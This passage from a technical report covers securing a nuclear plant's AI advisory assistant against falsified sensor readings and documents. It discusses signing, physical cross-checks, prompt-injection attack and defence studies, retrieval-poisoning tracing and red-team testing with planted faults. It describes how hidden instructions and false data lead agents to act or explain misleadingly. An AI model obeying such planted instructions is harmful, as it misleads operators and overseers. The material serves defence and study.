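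Chae and colleagues describe a Korean diagnostic system that tries to repair bad signals. Before making a diagnosis, it checks whether the readings resemble its training data and reconstructs those that don't. This could keep the diagnosis working when a sensor fails, though the paper gives no success rates. But a rare accident also produces unfamiliar readings, so the software might replace true readings with more ordinary ones. The plant should keep the original readings and show operators which values the software has replaced.

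### Signatures, counters and clocks

Detectors can only infer from the values whether someone changed them. A digital signature lets software check directly for changes, at least those made after signing. The device signs each reading, and the assistant's checking program verifies the signature as it does for documents.

The signature has to cover the tag name, value, unit, time and the version of the scaling settings. If it covered only the value, an intruder could take a genuine reading from one tank and attach it to another.

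Small devices often use a message authentication code instead of a digital signature. This is a short code computed with a secret key that sender and receiver share. It takes less computing power, but anyone who can check the code can also forge it. In the example, an office administrator who could read the key on the assistant's server could produce false readings with valid codes. Digital signatures are the better choice for data that leave the plant network, because the office needs only the public key, which can't be used to forge signatures.

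Signing readings in batches keeps the extra data small. At 2,000 readings a second, one 64-byte signature for each second's batch adds about 5.5 megabytes a day, while signing every reading separately would add 11 gigabytes.

When the historian later fills in points dropped by compression, it calculates them, so they have no device signature. The plant can store the signed originals for important tags, or have a protected machine check the signatures before compression and sign the compressed data. The same options apply to any program that averages readings or converts them to a different interval for the model.

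An intruder can also record signed readings and resend them later. A counter prevents this. The device increases the counter by one with every reading, and the receiver rejects any reading whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. If the last accepted reading was number 5,000,120, the receiver rejects number 5,000,060 as old. A jump to 5,000,125 shows that four readings are missing.

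A message counter doesn't reveal a steady delay. If an intruder delays every message by half an hour but keeps them in order, the count has no gaps. The receiver therefore also has to compare each message's time stamp with its own clock and reject readings more than, say, five seconds old. Both clocks then need protection, because someone who sets the receiver's clock back by half an hour makes the old readings look fresh.

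Plants also have to plan for ordinary maintenance. A replacement device may start counting from zero, and the receiver will reject everything it sends until someone registers it. If registration is slow, staff will be tempted to switch off the check.

Signing works best close to the sensor. A signature made in the historian protects the office copy but not the data on its way to the historian, and a signature made in the controller would not have helped against Stuxnet. The private key needs the same protection as the key used to sign documents. According to Langner, Stuxnet's later version used stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate driver software.

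### Separate routes for redundant sensors

In the gauge example, if all three gauges feed one controller, an intruder needs to break into only that controller to raise all three readings by 6. If each gauge has its own controller, cable and user accounts, the intruder has to break into three. Separation helps less if the controllers are the same model with the same password, because the method that works on one will then work on all.

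The routes also have to stay separate until something compares the readings. If that happens only after the readings reach the historian, one historian administrator can still change all three. The plant can avoid this by comparing them earlier or by having each controller sign its own readings. Nuclear plants already separate the redundant channels of their safety systems, under independence rules that a later section covers, but the copies of the readings that go to a monitoring model often travel together.

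### Checking readings against physics

Cross-checking different kinds of measurement forces an intruder to falsify more signals. Suppose a pump draws 50 cubic metres an hour from a 500-cubic-metre tank, so the level falls by 10 percentage points an hour. If the intruder freezes the displayed level while the flow meter still shows 50, the displayed level and the level calculated from the flow diverge by one point every six minutes. With a tolerance of 2 points, the check raises an alarm after 12 minutes. To avoid the alarm, the intruder must also falsify the flow reading, and perhaps the pump's motor current.

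Dahm and colleagues judge whether such a check is sensitive enough by comparing the smallest deviation it can detect with the smallest that causes harm. In the example, operators switch at 15% and the pump fails at 8%, so a false display causes a failure only if it reads at least 7 points too high. A check that detects a 2-point deviation would catch the falsification well before that. If its tolerance were 10 points, an intruder could cause the failure without setting it off.

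A check that looks only at recent data can miss slow changes. If the intruder adds 0.1 points a day while the tank stands ready, each day's change is too small to notice, but after 70 days the display reads 7 points too high. The calculation therefore has to start from a level that someone has confirmed independently, for example by reading a sight glass on the tank every week. If the monitoring model retrains itself, the plant should also keep an older version for comparison.

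These checks are weak against replayed recordings when a plant runs steadily, because yesterday's readings fit today's conditions almost as well as live ones. Watermarking is meant to expose such replays. The control system adds small random movements to, say, a valve, and the software checks that the flow responds. A recording shows the response to yesterday's movements, so it doesn't match. Dahm and colleagues credit Mo and Sinopoli with proposing this in 2009, after proving that a standard statistical detector can miss a replay in a steady linear system.

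Watermarking makes control slightly worse, which is a serious drawback in a reactor. Operators could get some of the benefit from equipment changes they make anyway. When staff test a backup pump, for example, the tank level, flow and motor current should all change at the recorded time. If they don't, someone should find out why. But these tests may be weeks apart, so they can't replace a continuous check.

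### What a one-way gateway does

A one-way gateway typically sends data as light through a fibre. The plant side has only a light source and the office side only a receiver, so no signal can travel back. This protects the plant because someone who takes over the AI assistant, or the office network around it, can't use that connection to reach a controller.

The gateway doesn't ensure that the data it sends out are accurate. It would have forwarded Stuxnet's 21 seconds of recorded readings just like genuine ones. It also doesn't stop an attack that enters the plant another way. Langner thinks the early version of Stuxnet arrived on an engineer's portable computer or a USB stick. Dahm and colleagues assume that their attacker is already inside the reactor's network, and recommend checks on the physical process as a further layer of defense behind firewalls and gateways.

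One-way traffic limits the other protections. The office side can't request a missing reading again, so the sender may have to transmit everything twice, and counters become the main way to notice a loss. The assistant also can't send the controller a random number to sign, which is a common way to prove that an answer is fresh, so it has to rely on time stamps.

The benefit disappears if the plant later adds a connection from the office side back to the plant side. If the plant moved the example assistant's advice from its separate screen to the control system's screens for convenience, it would need such a connection, which an intruder could try to use.

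The table compares the protections against four ways of falsifying the tank level:

| Falsification | Signature made in the controller, with counter and time | Second level sensor on a separate route | Physical cross-check | One-way gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted calibration in the transmitter | No help | Shows a disagreement | Works if the shift exceeds the tolerance | No help |
| Recorded values inside the controller | No help | Shows a disagreement once the true level changes | Works if the flow reading comes through another controller | Blocks only intruders who come through that connection |
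| Old messages replayed on the plant network | Rejects them | Shows a disagreement once the true level changes | Works once the level should have changed | Blocks only intruders who come through that connection |
| Changed value in the office copy | Rejects it | Works if the intruder can't change the second reading too | Works if the intruder leaves the flow reading alone | No help |

A signature is the most dependable protection for sensor data on the later part of its route, but only independent measurements help at the start. If the example plant has to choose, it could protect the office copy first, because a stolen password that opens this copy would also give access to the document and procedure texts.

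### Transmitters that cannot sign

Many transmitters in existing plants send only an analogue electrical current, which carries no device name, timestamp or counter, so there is nothing in it to sign. However, an intruder on the network can't change that current. Someone has to physically reach the transmitter, the cable or a cabinet along the way.

Many of these transmitters also accept digital commands over the two wires that carry the analogue signal, including commands that change the measuring range. Some have a switch that blocks such changes, and the plant should keep it in the locked position except during calibration. After calibration, technicians should compare the range with the approved value before they leave.

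The plant can sign sensor readings where the current is first digitized. A small signing device in the same locked cabinet as the controller's input can measure the current through an isolator, so that it doesn't disturb the original signal. Software then compares the device's signed reading with the controller's value. If the two differ by more than their normal measurement error, someone may have changed the scaling or taken over the controller. A device like this at Natanz, connected ahead of the electronics that Stuxnet manipulated, would probably have shown the rising pressure.

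The signing device must not share accounts or maintenance laptops with the controller, or the same intruder could alter both. The signing device also can't detect a false current, so the cable and the transmitter still need locks, seals and regular calibration with tools that the plant has checked.

Fitting such a device to all 2,000 tags would be expensive and would add a lot of equipment to maintain. If 60 tags feed the advice that operators use in an emergency, the plant could start with those. For the rest, it could sign the data as they leave the historian and accept that only the existing access controls protect them before that point.

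Replacing an old transmitter with a digital one that signs its own readings puts the signature as close to the measurement as possible. But an attacker could target the new device's software, updates or key. If the old transmitter works well and its cable runs only a few metres through a locked room, it may be safer to keep it and add a signing device at the end of the cable.

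## Limiting the harm when altered data get through

Even a plant that signs its documents, procedures and sensor readings will sometimes pass altered data to its AI system. A signature, for example, doesn't reveal changes made before signing. The model may then follow an instruction hidden in the text, or an operator may act on a false value, so the plant also has to limit the harm altered data can do.

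### Why filters and warnings don't stop injected instructions

The simplest defence against prompt injection is a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's analysis for the UK National Cyber Security Centre, advises caution about such filters because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. Another common defence is a standing instruction that tells the model not to obey commands it finds in documents. But that instruction is only more text in the prompt, and the model may give the hidden command more weight.

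Published test results can make these defences look much better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Many of those tests used fixed lists of known attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.

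*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 935 known injection attacks on an agent (a language model that can use other software) running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Only 0.2% succeeded, even without added defences. Training has evidently made models more resistant to familiar attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If each of 1,000 planted texts had an independent 0.2% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

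Checks outside the model work better than the model's own defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Its developers knew which secrets to look for, so filtering was probably easier than it would be in a plant, where operators don't know in advance which false number will appear. A plant's software therefore needs approved values for comparison.

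### Taking away the power to act

A more dependable approach is to accept that the model may obey a hidden command and to limit the harm it can do if it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforcing limits in the software around it. David C suggests estimating the worst case by assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

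The example assistant has no control outputs, so a hidden command can't make it stop a pump. But a ban on write access has to cover more than pumps and valves. Suppose the plant let the assistant manage work orders, mark sensor anomalies as harmless and save notes for later conversations. A hidden command in a supplier's manual could then cancel a pump inspection or make the monitoring software less sensitive to a failing bearing. The plant should remove such rights from the assistant's user accounts, because the model might ignore an instruction not to use them.

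If the plant's operators do want some of these functions, they can choose from the six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The table applies the designs to a plant.

| Design | Example at the plant | What altered records can still do | Cost in usefulness |
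|---|---|---|---|
| Select from a fixed list | The model picks a procedure number and never reads the pages that open | Show false text on the screen | The model can't explain or combine what it finds |
| Plan first | Before opening any record, the model decides to read the pump's history and draft one work order | Change what the work order says | The model can't change its plan if the history reveals another problem |
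| Separate readers | A separate copy of the model reads each inspection report and answers only "overdue" or "not overdue" | Falsify the answer for that report | Staff have to define the possible answers in advance |
| Two models | One model controls the tools without seeing the records, and another reads the records without having tools | Falsify the values that the reader extracts | The controlling model can't react to what the records contain |
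| Write a program first | The model writes a short program for the task before any record opens | Falsify the values that the program handles | The program can't deal with surprises |
| Remove unneeded text | Software deletes the worker's question before the model summarises the passages it found | Falsify the summary | The summary may not fit the question |

One of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies, a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets, resembles the example assistant. In the safer version, the model only finds the relevant parts, and the software displays them word for word. The patient sees only genuine leaflet text, but someone who manipulates the search could still keep a warning off the screen.

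These designs restrict what the model does, but the data can still be false. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving agents false data that looked like trustworthy records, such as a message with a false sender. In simulated office tasks, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time without added defences and 25% of the time against a two-model design. Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed correctly from 86.5% to 36.5%. The loss could be smaller at a plant, where an assistant does only a few kinds of task and engineers can write rules for each, but the experiment didn't cover such a system.

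David C also recommends a simpler rule: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that one person who proposed such a rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The rule limits an advisory system much less. An outsider who writes an operating-experience report has no right to change anything at the plant, so an assistant that reads the report may only display text, which is all operators need from it.

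### Checking advice against operating limits

Text on a screen can still mislead an operator, so the plant should also check the advice. An ordinary program can compare each recommendation with limits the plant's engineers have approved. For the backup pumps, it could block any advice that gives a switching level below 15% or recommends waiting when the tank is already below 15%.

The list of limits can be short. If 60 sensor tags feed the emergency advice and each has an upper and a lower limit, the list has 120 values, which an engineer could check against the design documents in 60 hours at half an hour per value. The plant should sign the list and keep it on a machine that the four office administrators can't access.

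A program can't reliably check free text, so the assistant has to give its advice in a fixed format. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes one for industrial advice. Each record includes the proposed action, the evidence for it, the assistant's authority and how to reverse the action. Software then checks the record in stages, starting with whether it is complete and ending with whether the plant's procedures allow the action and its predicted physical effects are acceptable. Advice that fails any check is rejected.

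Two details of the framework help against tampering. The assistant can't gain authority by claiming that the situation demands it, so a hidden command containing that claim has no effect. When the evidence is poor, "verify", "hold" and "escalate" are valid answers, so the assistant can pass without recommending a physical action.

ADMITBench evaluates advice and has profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues stress that passing it doesn't certify a system as safe. Such checks also depend on accurate inputs. A simulation that starts from a false tank level may predict a good result for a harmful action. Range limits also miss false values inside the permitted range. If bolt torques can be anywhere from 40 to 60, the program accepts a false 45 as readily as the correct 54. When the exact value matters, it has to be compared with the signed source.

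### When two sources disagree

The rule against waiting below 15% works only if the checking program receives the true level. The plant could therefore send the program readings from a second level sensor by a route that bypasses the historian and the office copy.

If the two readings disagree, the assistant should withhold any advice that depends on them, show both values and direct the operator to the control panel. It shouldn't average them. If the true level is 14% and the false reading is 24%, the average is 19%, and the operators would wait. The language model also shouldn't judge which reading is more plausible, because a false entry in the maintenance log could lead it to treat the accurate sensor as broken.

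Sensors sometimes disagree even when no one has tampered with them, so an assistant that withholds advice when they disagree will sometimes do so when there is no attack. Suppose each of the 60 tags has a second sensor, and each pair disagrees 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. If the assistant withheld all advice whenever any pair disagreed, it would give no advice almost 6% of the time. If it withheld only the advice that used the disputed tag, a typical recommendation based on three tags would be unavailable about 0.3% of the time.

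An intruder can also make the system refuse to give advice by altering one source. Getting no advice is better than getting false advice only if operators can manage without it.

When readings disagree, acting on the more cautious value can still cause damage. Switching a pump's water source too early does little harm if the other source is clean, but if it is untreated lake water, an early switch could foul the steam generators, and an intruder might want that. Engineers should decide in advance, for each quantity, what operators should do when the readings disagree.

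### Working without the assistant

Control engineers have long used a similar idea in Simplex designs, which Misra and colleagues describe. In these designs, an advanced controller may operate only while a simpler, trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. For an advisory system, the fallback is a crew that can do the same job with panel instruments and printed procedures.

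According to a joint report by the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators, quoted by Hansen on the news site MeriTalk, no method currently exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. A plant therefore can't include a credible failure probability for the assistant in its safety study. The prudent course is to give the assistant no credit in that study and show that the plant meets its safety requirements with the assistant switched off.

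Crews also have to stay in practice at manual work. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for handling faults and found that users of the most automated one had problems when they had to return to manual work. Some simulator sessions should therefore run without the assistant. The shift supervisor should be able to turn the assistant off without calling the IT department, and its screen should then go blank so that outdated advice does not stay on display.

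### How often people accept wrong advice

Suppliers and plant owners often name the human operator as the final safeguard. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it hadn't checked it properly against the available readings. Only a minority of the participants who had made all the necessary checks made this mistake.

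Checking helps a great deal, but it can fail. Experiments by Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people notice a contradictory reading and dismiss it, while others look at it without taking it in.

Trained professionals might do better than the engineering students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, but experience doesn't remove the problem of over-reliance. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but wrong advice made them worse than with no aid, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. An assistant might therefore do less harm if it gave only facts, but Manzey and colleagues found over-reliance regardless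 of how much their aids did.

People sometimes trust automation too little. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports a simulator experiment for the NRC in which novices generally trusted an automated procedure aid less than its high reliability warranted, with large differences between individuals. An operator who distrusts good advice may waste time in an emergency, so simply telling crews to be suspicious isn't a solution.

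There is little direct evidence from nuclear control rooms. In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) put two licensed operators in a full-scale simulator and had some displays falsely show normal conditions while the reactor was losing coolant. The core had enough cooling in every run. The operators noticed that some indications didn't fit, and joked after one run that it could be a cyberattack. In a presentation of the same name, Adams (2019) adds that the two had 60 years of combined experience and that the plant's automatic systems sometimes acted before they did. The result is reassuring about the plant as a whole, but a test with one crew can't show how often operators would catch false data.

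The operators also said that their job in an emergency is to follow the procedures and to diagnose the problem after the plant is stable. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) reports that crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway also mostly put strict adherence to procedures first. This habit probably helps when a display is wrong and the procedure is right, but it would make an altered procedure more dangerous because the crew would be relying on the changed text.

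If a crew accepted wrong advice 21% of the time, its judgement would remove about four-fifths of the risk. At 75%, it would remove only a quarter. Neither figure transfers directly to licensed operators, so a plant should measure its own crews. It could use the method from Watkins and colleagues' second experiment, in which 31 novices worked through 45 procedure steps with an aid that gave the wrong result on six. Until a plant has such figures, it has no basis for treating the operator as a strong barrier. Two operators who read the same screen don't count as two independent checks.

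### What helps an operator catch an error

An operator needs instruments that bypass the AI and are easy to consult. In the simulation used by Manzey and colleagues, participants had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting them took extra effort. If the tank gauge is across the room, some operators won't walk over to it. The plant should put the assistant's screen beside the gauge. An alarm is better still, because it also reaches operators who don't doubt the assistant.

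Ordinary software should fetch the source from the signed store and display it next to the answer. An explanation written by the model isn't enough. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents asked for the user's approval before acting, but based their explanations on the false data, which made the actions look safe. A confidence score can also mislead, since a model can assign high confidence to a false reading. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that people used automated advice more accurately when the automation was more transparent, but that information about its confidence had no such effect.

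Checking also takes time, which the plant can provide by prompting the operator early. If the tank level falls by 10 percentage points an hour, the assistant could ask the operator to compare its reading with the panel when the tank is at 25%, an hour before the switch is due. Extra time doesn't guarantee that the operator will check, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that people relied on automation more under time pressure in some studies and less in others.

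Training can make people more likely to check a system's advice. In the life-support experiments, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnosis without verifying it. Simulator sessions should therefore include cases where the system gives wrong advice.

### One false reading and one false document

The example assistant shows how these limits work together. In the first case, the true tank level is 14%, but an intruder has changed the office copy to show 24%. The operators should have switched to another water source at 15%. If they wait for the assistant's reading to fall to that level, the pump will fail after 36 minutes, when the screen shows 18%. In the second case, the reading is correct, but a false document leads the assistant to give 5% as the switching level.

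| Limit | False reading of 24% | False document giving 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No write access | The assistant can't stop the pump, but operators may wait too long | The assistant can't stop the pump, but operators may wait too long |
| Fixed check of the advice | Fails if the program reads the office copy, works if it reads the second sensor | Blocks the advice, because 5% is below the approved 15% |
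| Independent second source | The separately wired alarm has sounded at 15% | The alarm sounds at 15%, and the printed procedure gives the right level |
| Refusal when sources conflict | Works if the software receives the second sensor's reading | Works if the software compares the document with the signed procedure |
| Fallback without the AI | Works once the crew turns to the panel and the printed procedure | Works once the crew turns to the panel and the printed procedure |
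| Operator's own judgement | Weak, because 24% looks normal | Better, if the operator remembers the right level |

The fallback depends on someone realising that the assistant is wrong, so the alarm is very important in both cases. The alarm has to use its own transmitter. If it shared one with the normal display, a single false calibration could both silence the alarm and raise the displayed level.

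A hidden instruction could also make the assistant say that no action is needed. The fixed check would block that advice as long as the program had the true level. If the instruction made the assistant leave out the tank, there would be nothing to check unless the program also required every answer about the backup pumps to state the level.

### What running the model on site changes

Suppliers often present on-site operation as a security feature. The plant runs the model on its own computers instead of sending questions and documents to a cloud provider. That traffic no longer needs an outside connection, and attackers can't get in through the provider's staff or accounts. The assistant keeps working if the internet link fails, and the provider can't replace the model without the plant's knowledge.

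A server that can't open any outside connection also prevents leaks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a hidden instruction in a document or website entered the app's stored memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. An isolated server couldn't have sent them, but the instruction would still have been in the memory and could have affected later answers.

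Running an AI system on site does not remove alterations already in its data. The example assistant runs on the plant's own office network, and both the false reading and the false document still reach it. Manuals, outside reports and software updates also keep arriving from other organisations, by network or on portable drives.

The plant also takes over work that a cloud provider would otherwise do, such as installing security updates, and may do it more slowly. Its administrators gain the power to replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions. The plant should therefore add the model files and these instructions to the signed manifest, and have someone other than the four office administrators approve each change to them.

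## Testing the protections, detecting tampering and recovering

Protections that look sound individually can still leave gaps between them. For example, the fingerprint check might skip files with unusual names, or a scan might finish just before the nightly import begins. A plant can look for such gaps by inserting false data into a copy of the system and counting how much gets through.

### Testing with planted errors

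The test copy needs the same model, software and settings as the real system. It should have no connection to that system, because a planted document that reached the real store would be as harmful as one from an intruder. Staff should keep a list of the planted files' fingerprints and scan the real store for them after the test.

The planted changes should resemble those a capable intruder would make, such as a deleted digit, a missing caution, a fake update notice, an hour of replayed readings or a tank level that drifts by 0.1 points a day. Testers should insert some false documents before approval, to test the reviewers as well as the software. They should also include unaltered cases, since a system that always raised an alarm would otherwise get a perfect score. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tested record-keeping software for AI agents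 on 120 runs with planted faults and 120 without.

For each planted change, staff record whether it reached the model, whether it changed the advice, and whether software or a person noticed. They should run the test once with every protection on and once with the fingerprint check off. Otherwise that check may stop nearly everything, and the plant learns nothing about the protections behind it. The table shows invented results for the example assistant with the check off:

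| Planted change | Number | Reached the model | Changed the advice | Changed the advice unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 100 | 62 | 41 | 9 |
| False sensor readings | 100 | 97 | 38 | 14 |
| Altered procedure steps | 100 | 90 | 3 | 1 |

Most altered procedure steps reach the model but do little harm, because operators read the signed master copy on a separate display. False readings are the bigger problem, since 14 of the 38 that changed the advice went unnoticed. This plant would therefore do better to spend its money on second sensors than on document filters. The overall total of 24 unnoticed changes in 300 would not have shown this.

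Software can run all 300 cases, but simulator time limits how many a crew can try. If crews catch the false advice in all 20 runs, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

### What a clean result shows

That 14% comes from a calculation that applies to any test without failures. Suppose that with every protection on, none of the 300 planted changes alters the advice. If each had an independent probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is 4.9%. The plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a success, the limit is

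$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials with no successes. A single success in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The same formula applies to false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia's software raised none in 120 clean runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.5%.

The trials have to be independent. If staff test 30 false documents with ten wordings of each question, and the ten wordings usually succeed or fail together, they have closer to 30 trials than 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate is nearly 10%. The number of changes that reached the model also matters. If only 60 of the 300 did, the test shows only that the later protections fail less than about 5% of the time.

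Random testing can miss a rare weakness. Suppose the fingerprint check skips one folder with 200 of the 40,000 documents. If staff alter 300 documents at random, there is a 22% chance that none comes from that folder, but an intruder who finds the folder can get past the check every time. Staff should therefore test every write point from the trace several times, however few documents pass through it.

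The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like those tried, and the results of Nasr and colleagues show that it may offer little assurance against an attacker who adapts. The plant should also hire testers who know the design and can revise their attacks after each failure. These testers can report what their effort achieved, such as "two specialists found no way through in 15 days", but nobody can convert that into a reliable percentage.

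A clean test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Shah and Kathrotia cite coding tests in which changing only the software around a model shifted its success rate by more than the gap between the top thirty entries on the leaderboard. The plant should therefore repeat the tests after any update to the model, the retriever or the conversion program.

### Twenty-nine false alarms a day

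In daily use, a detector also has to avoid giving staff too many false alarms. If software checks each of the example assistant's 2,000 tags once a minute, it makes 2.88 million checks a day. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would produce about 29 false alarms a day, which would take one person more than seven hours to investigate at 15 minutes each. If real tampering happened once a year, staff would investigate about 10,500 false alarms for every real one, and they would probably stop taking alarms seriously long before the real one came.

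There are several ways to reduce the number, and each gives an intruder something to exploit:

| Change | False alarms left | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold from 4.4 to 5.3 standard deviations | About 2 a week | Smaller false deviations |
| Wait for two bad checks in a row | Almost none if errors are independent, many more if they last | Changes that end within a minute or two |
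| Check every ten minutes | About 3 a day | Changes that begin and end between checks |
| Check only the 60 tags behind emergency advice | About 1 a day | Tampering with the other 1,940 tags |
| Require two different detection methods to agree | Few, if the methods make different mistakes | Tampering that only one method can detect |
| Combine related alarms into one | Depends on how many share a cause | A false reading hidden among the effects of a known fault |
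| Silence tags during maintenance | Depends on the schedule | Tampering timed for maintenance |

The figures for the threshold assume that measurement noise follows a normal distribution. Real signals often have more extreme values, so the plant should set the threshold from its own records. Waiting for a second bad check can also prevent fewer false alarms than expected, because a sensor that reads badly now will probably still do so a minute later. If errors were independent from minute to minute, two in a row would cause a false alarm about once in ten years.

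For the example plant, a reasonable compromise is to alert staff immediately about the 60 important tags and put the rest on a list that an engineer reviews each day. Failed signatures need their own alarm. Measurement noise can't make a signature fail, so each failure means something went wrong, even if the cause is usually an expired key.

Detectors for false documents also raise false alerts. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the words in each retrieved passage that most influence the model's answer. If the same words recur across several passages, it raises an alert. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of attacks and gave a false alert on 13% of ordinary questions. A stricter setting cut false alerts to about 8%, which is still nearly 40 false alerts a day for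 a system that answers 500 ordinary questions daily.

A plant might see more false alerts, because its documents often repeat each other. When several sound passages supported the same answer, the false-alert rate at the balanced setting rose to 39%, though this test used only 17 questions. Chen and colleagues recommend the method only for initial screening, and they have not validated it against a single false document.

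### Recording enough to reconstruct an answer

When an alarm is real, staff have to find out what the assistant told people and why. Asking the same question again isn't enough. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) points out that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice, so the original output has to be in the log. For the example assistant, each answer needs a record like this:

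| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Time, user and exact question | Staff can find and warn the person who received the answer |
| Text, source, revision and fingerprint of every passage | Staff can see what the model read, even if someone has since changed the store |
| Passages that the retriever found but the software removed | A filter may have discarded the correct passage |
| Sensor values with their times, counters and signature results | Staff can compare them with the original measurements |
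| Complete prompt, including saved notes | A hidden instruction may be in any part of it |
| Versions of the model, its settings, the index and the manifest | Staff can rebuild the same system for a test |
| Model's raw output and the text on the screen | A later program may have changed or blocked the answer |
| Result of each check | Staff can see which protection failed |

The record should hold the text of each passage as well as its fingerprint, because a fingerprint can prove that a passage has changed but does not reveal the false wording. At 50 kilobytes per answer and 500 answers a day, the record grows by about 9 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store.

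An intruder will want to alter the log too. Each record can include the fingerprint of the one before it, so deleting or editing a record breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint, a case that Shah and Kathrotia exclude from their design. The plant can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint every hour to a machine that the four office administrators can't access. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of record to the fine-tuning and deployment of models, which helps staff trace how the version in use was produced.

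Shah and Kathrotia tested how the choice of records affects whether software can trace a failure to its source. They planted six kinds of fault, including hidden instructions and lost constraints, and had the software work backwards from the failure. With full records of what passed between the agent's context, memory and tools, it found the exact faulty step in 98.3% of faulty runs. With logs of two more conventional kinds, it found the step in only 10.8% and 16.7% of them. Removing the links between each piece of text and its source from the full records lowered the success rate to 48.3%. The full records averaged about 500 bytes, excluding the texts they pointed to. They were designed with these kinds of fault in mind, so unfamiliar faults would probably be harder to locate.

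### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Comparing fingerprints is the quickest way to find a signed document that someone has altered. Tracing methods are more useful for documents that have no signature or were already false when signed.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, trace a wrong answer to the words that caused it. Their program takes the logged prompt, hides one passage at a time and asks the model again. If hiding a passage makes the wrong answer disappear, the program repeats the process with that passage's sentences and then with shorter and shorter phrases. Cui and Liu tested it with five attacks on six models and scored how well the highlighted characters matched the false text, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score for each attack ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one set of questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a harder one.

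The tests favored the method because they counted only cases in which the wrong answer matched a false claim in a retrieved passage. There is also little evidence for GPT-5 mini, which declined to answer most of the questions when under attack. More importantly for a plant, the program can't trace an omission, because a deleted caution leaves no false text to hide.

The program also examines only the passages in the prompt. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, warn that other false texts may rank just below these passages and replace any that staff remove. Their program, RAGOrigin, therefore works down the ranking in groups of five until at least half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text by how closely it matches the question and how strongly it favours the wrong answer, and separates the texts into two clusters. On five question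 sets, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of the sound texts it examined and missed less than 1% of the false ones. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

These results come from attacks with five false texts per question. Sorting documents into two clusters always produces a suspect group, even if the error came from the model itself. An engineer should compare the flagged documents with independent sources before deleting anything.

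The false text can also mislead the tracing tool. RAGForensics, an older program described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), uses a language model to judge which retrieved texts are false. Zhang and colleagues found that it missed 79% of the false texts in one attack because instructions inside them misled the model. Staff who use AI to analyse an incident should run it on an isolated machine and prevent it from changing the evidence.

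### Recovering in the right order

The order of recovery matters because a hasty repair can destroy evidence or bring the false data back. The plant should take these steps:

1. Withdraw the AI's advice.
2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Compare the stored data with the signed manifest.
4. Rebuild the index from known-good copies.
5. Find past answers that used the altered data.
6. Test the system again before returning it to use.

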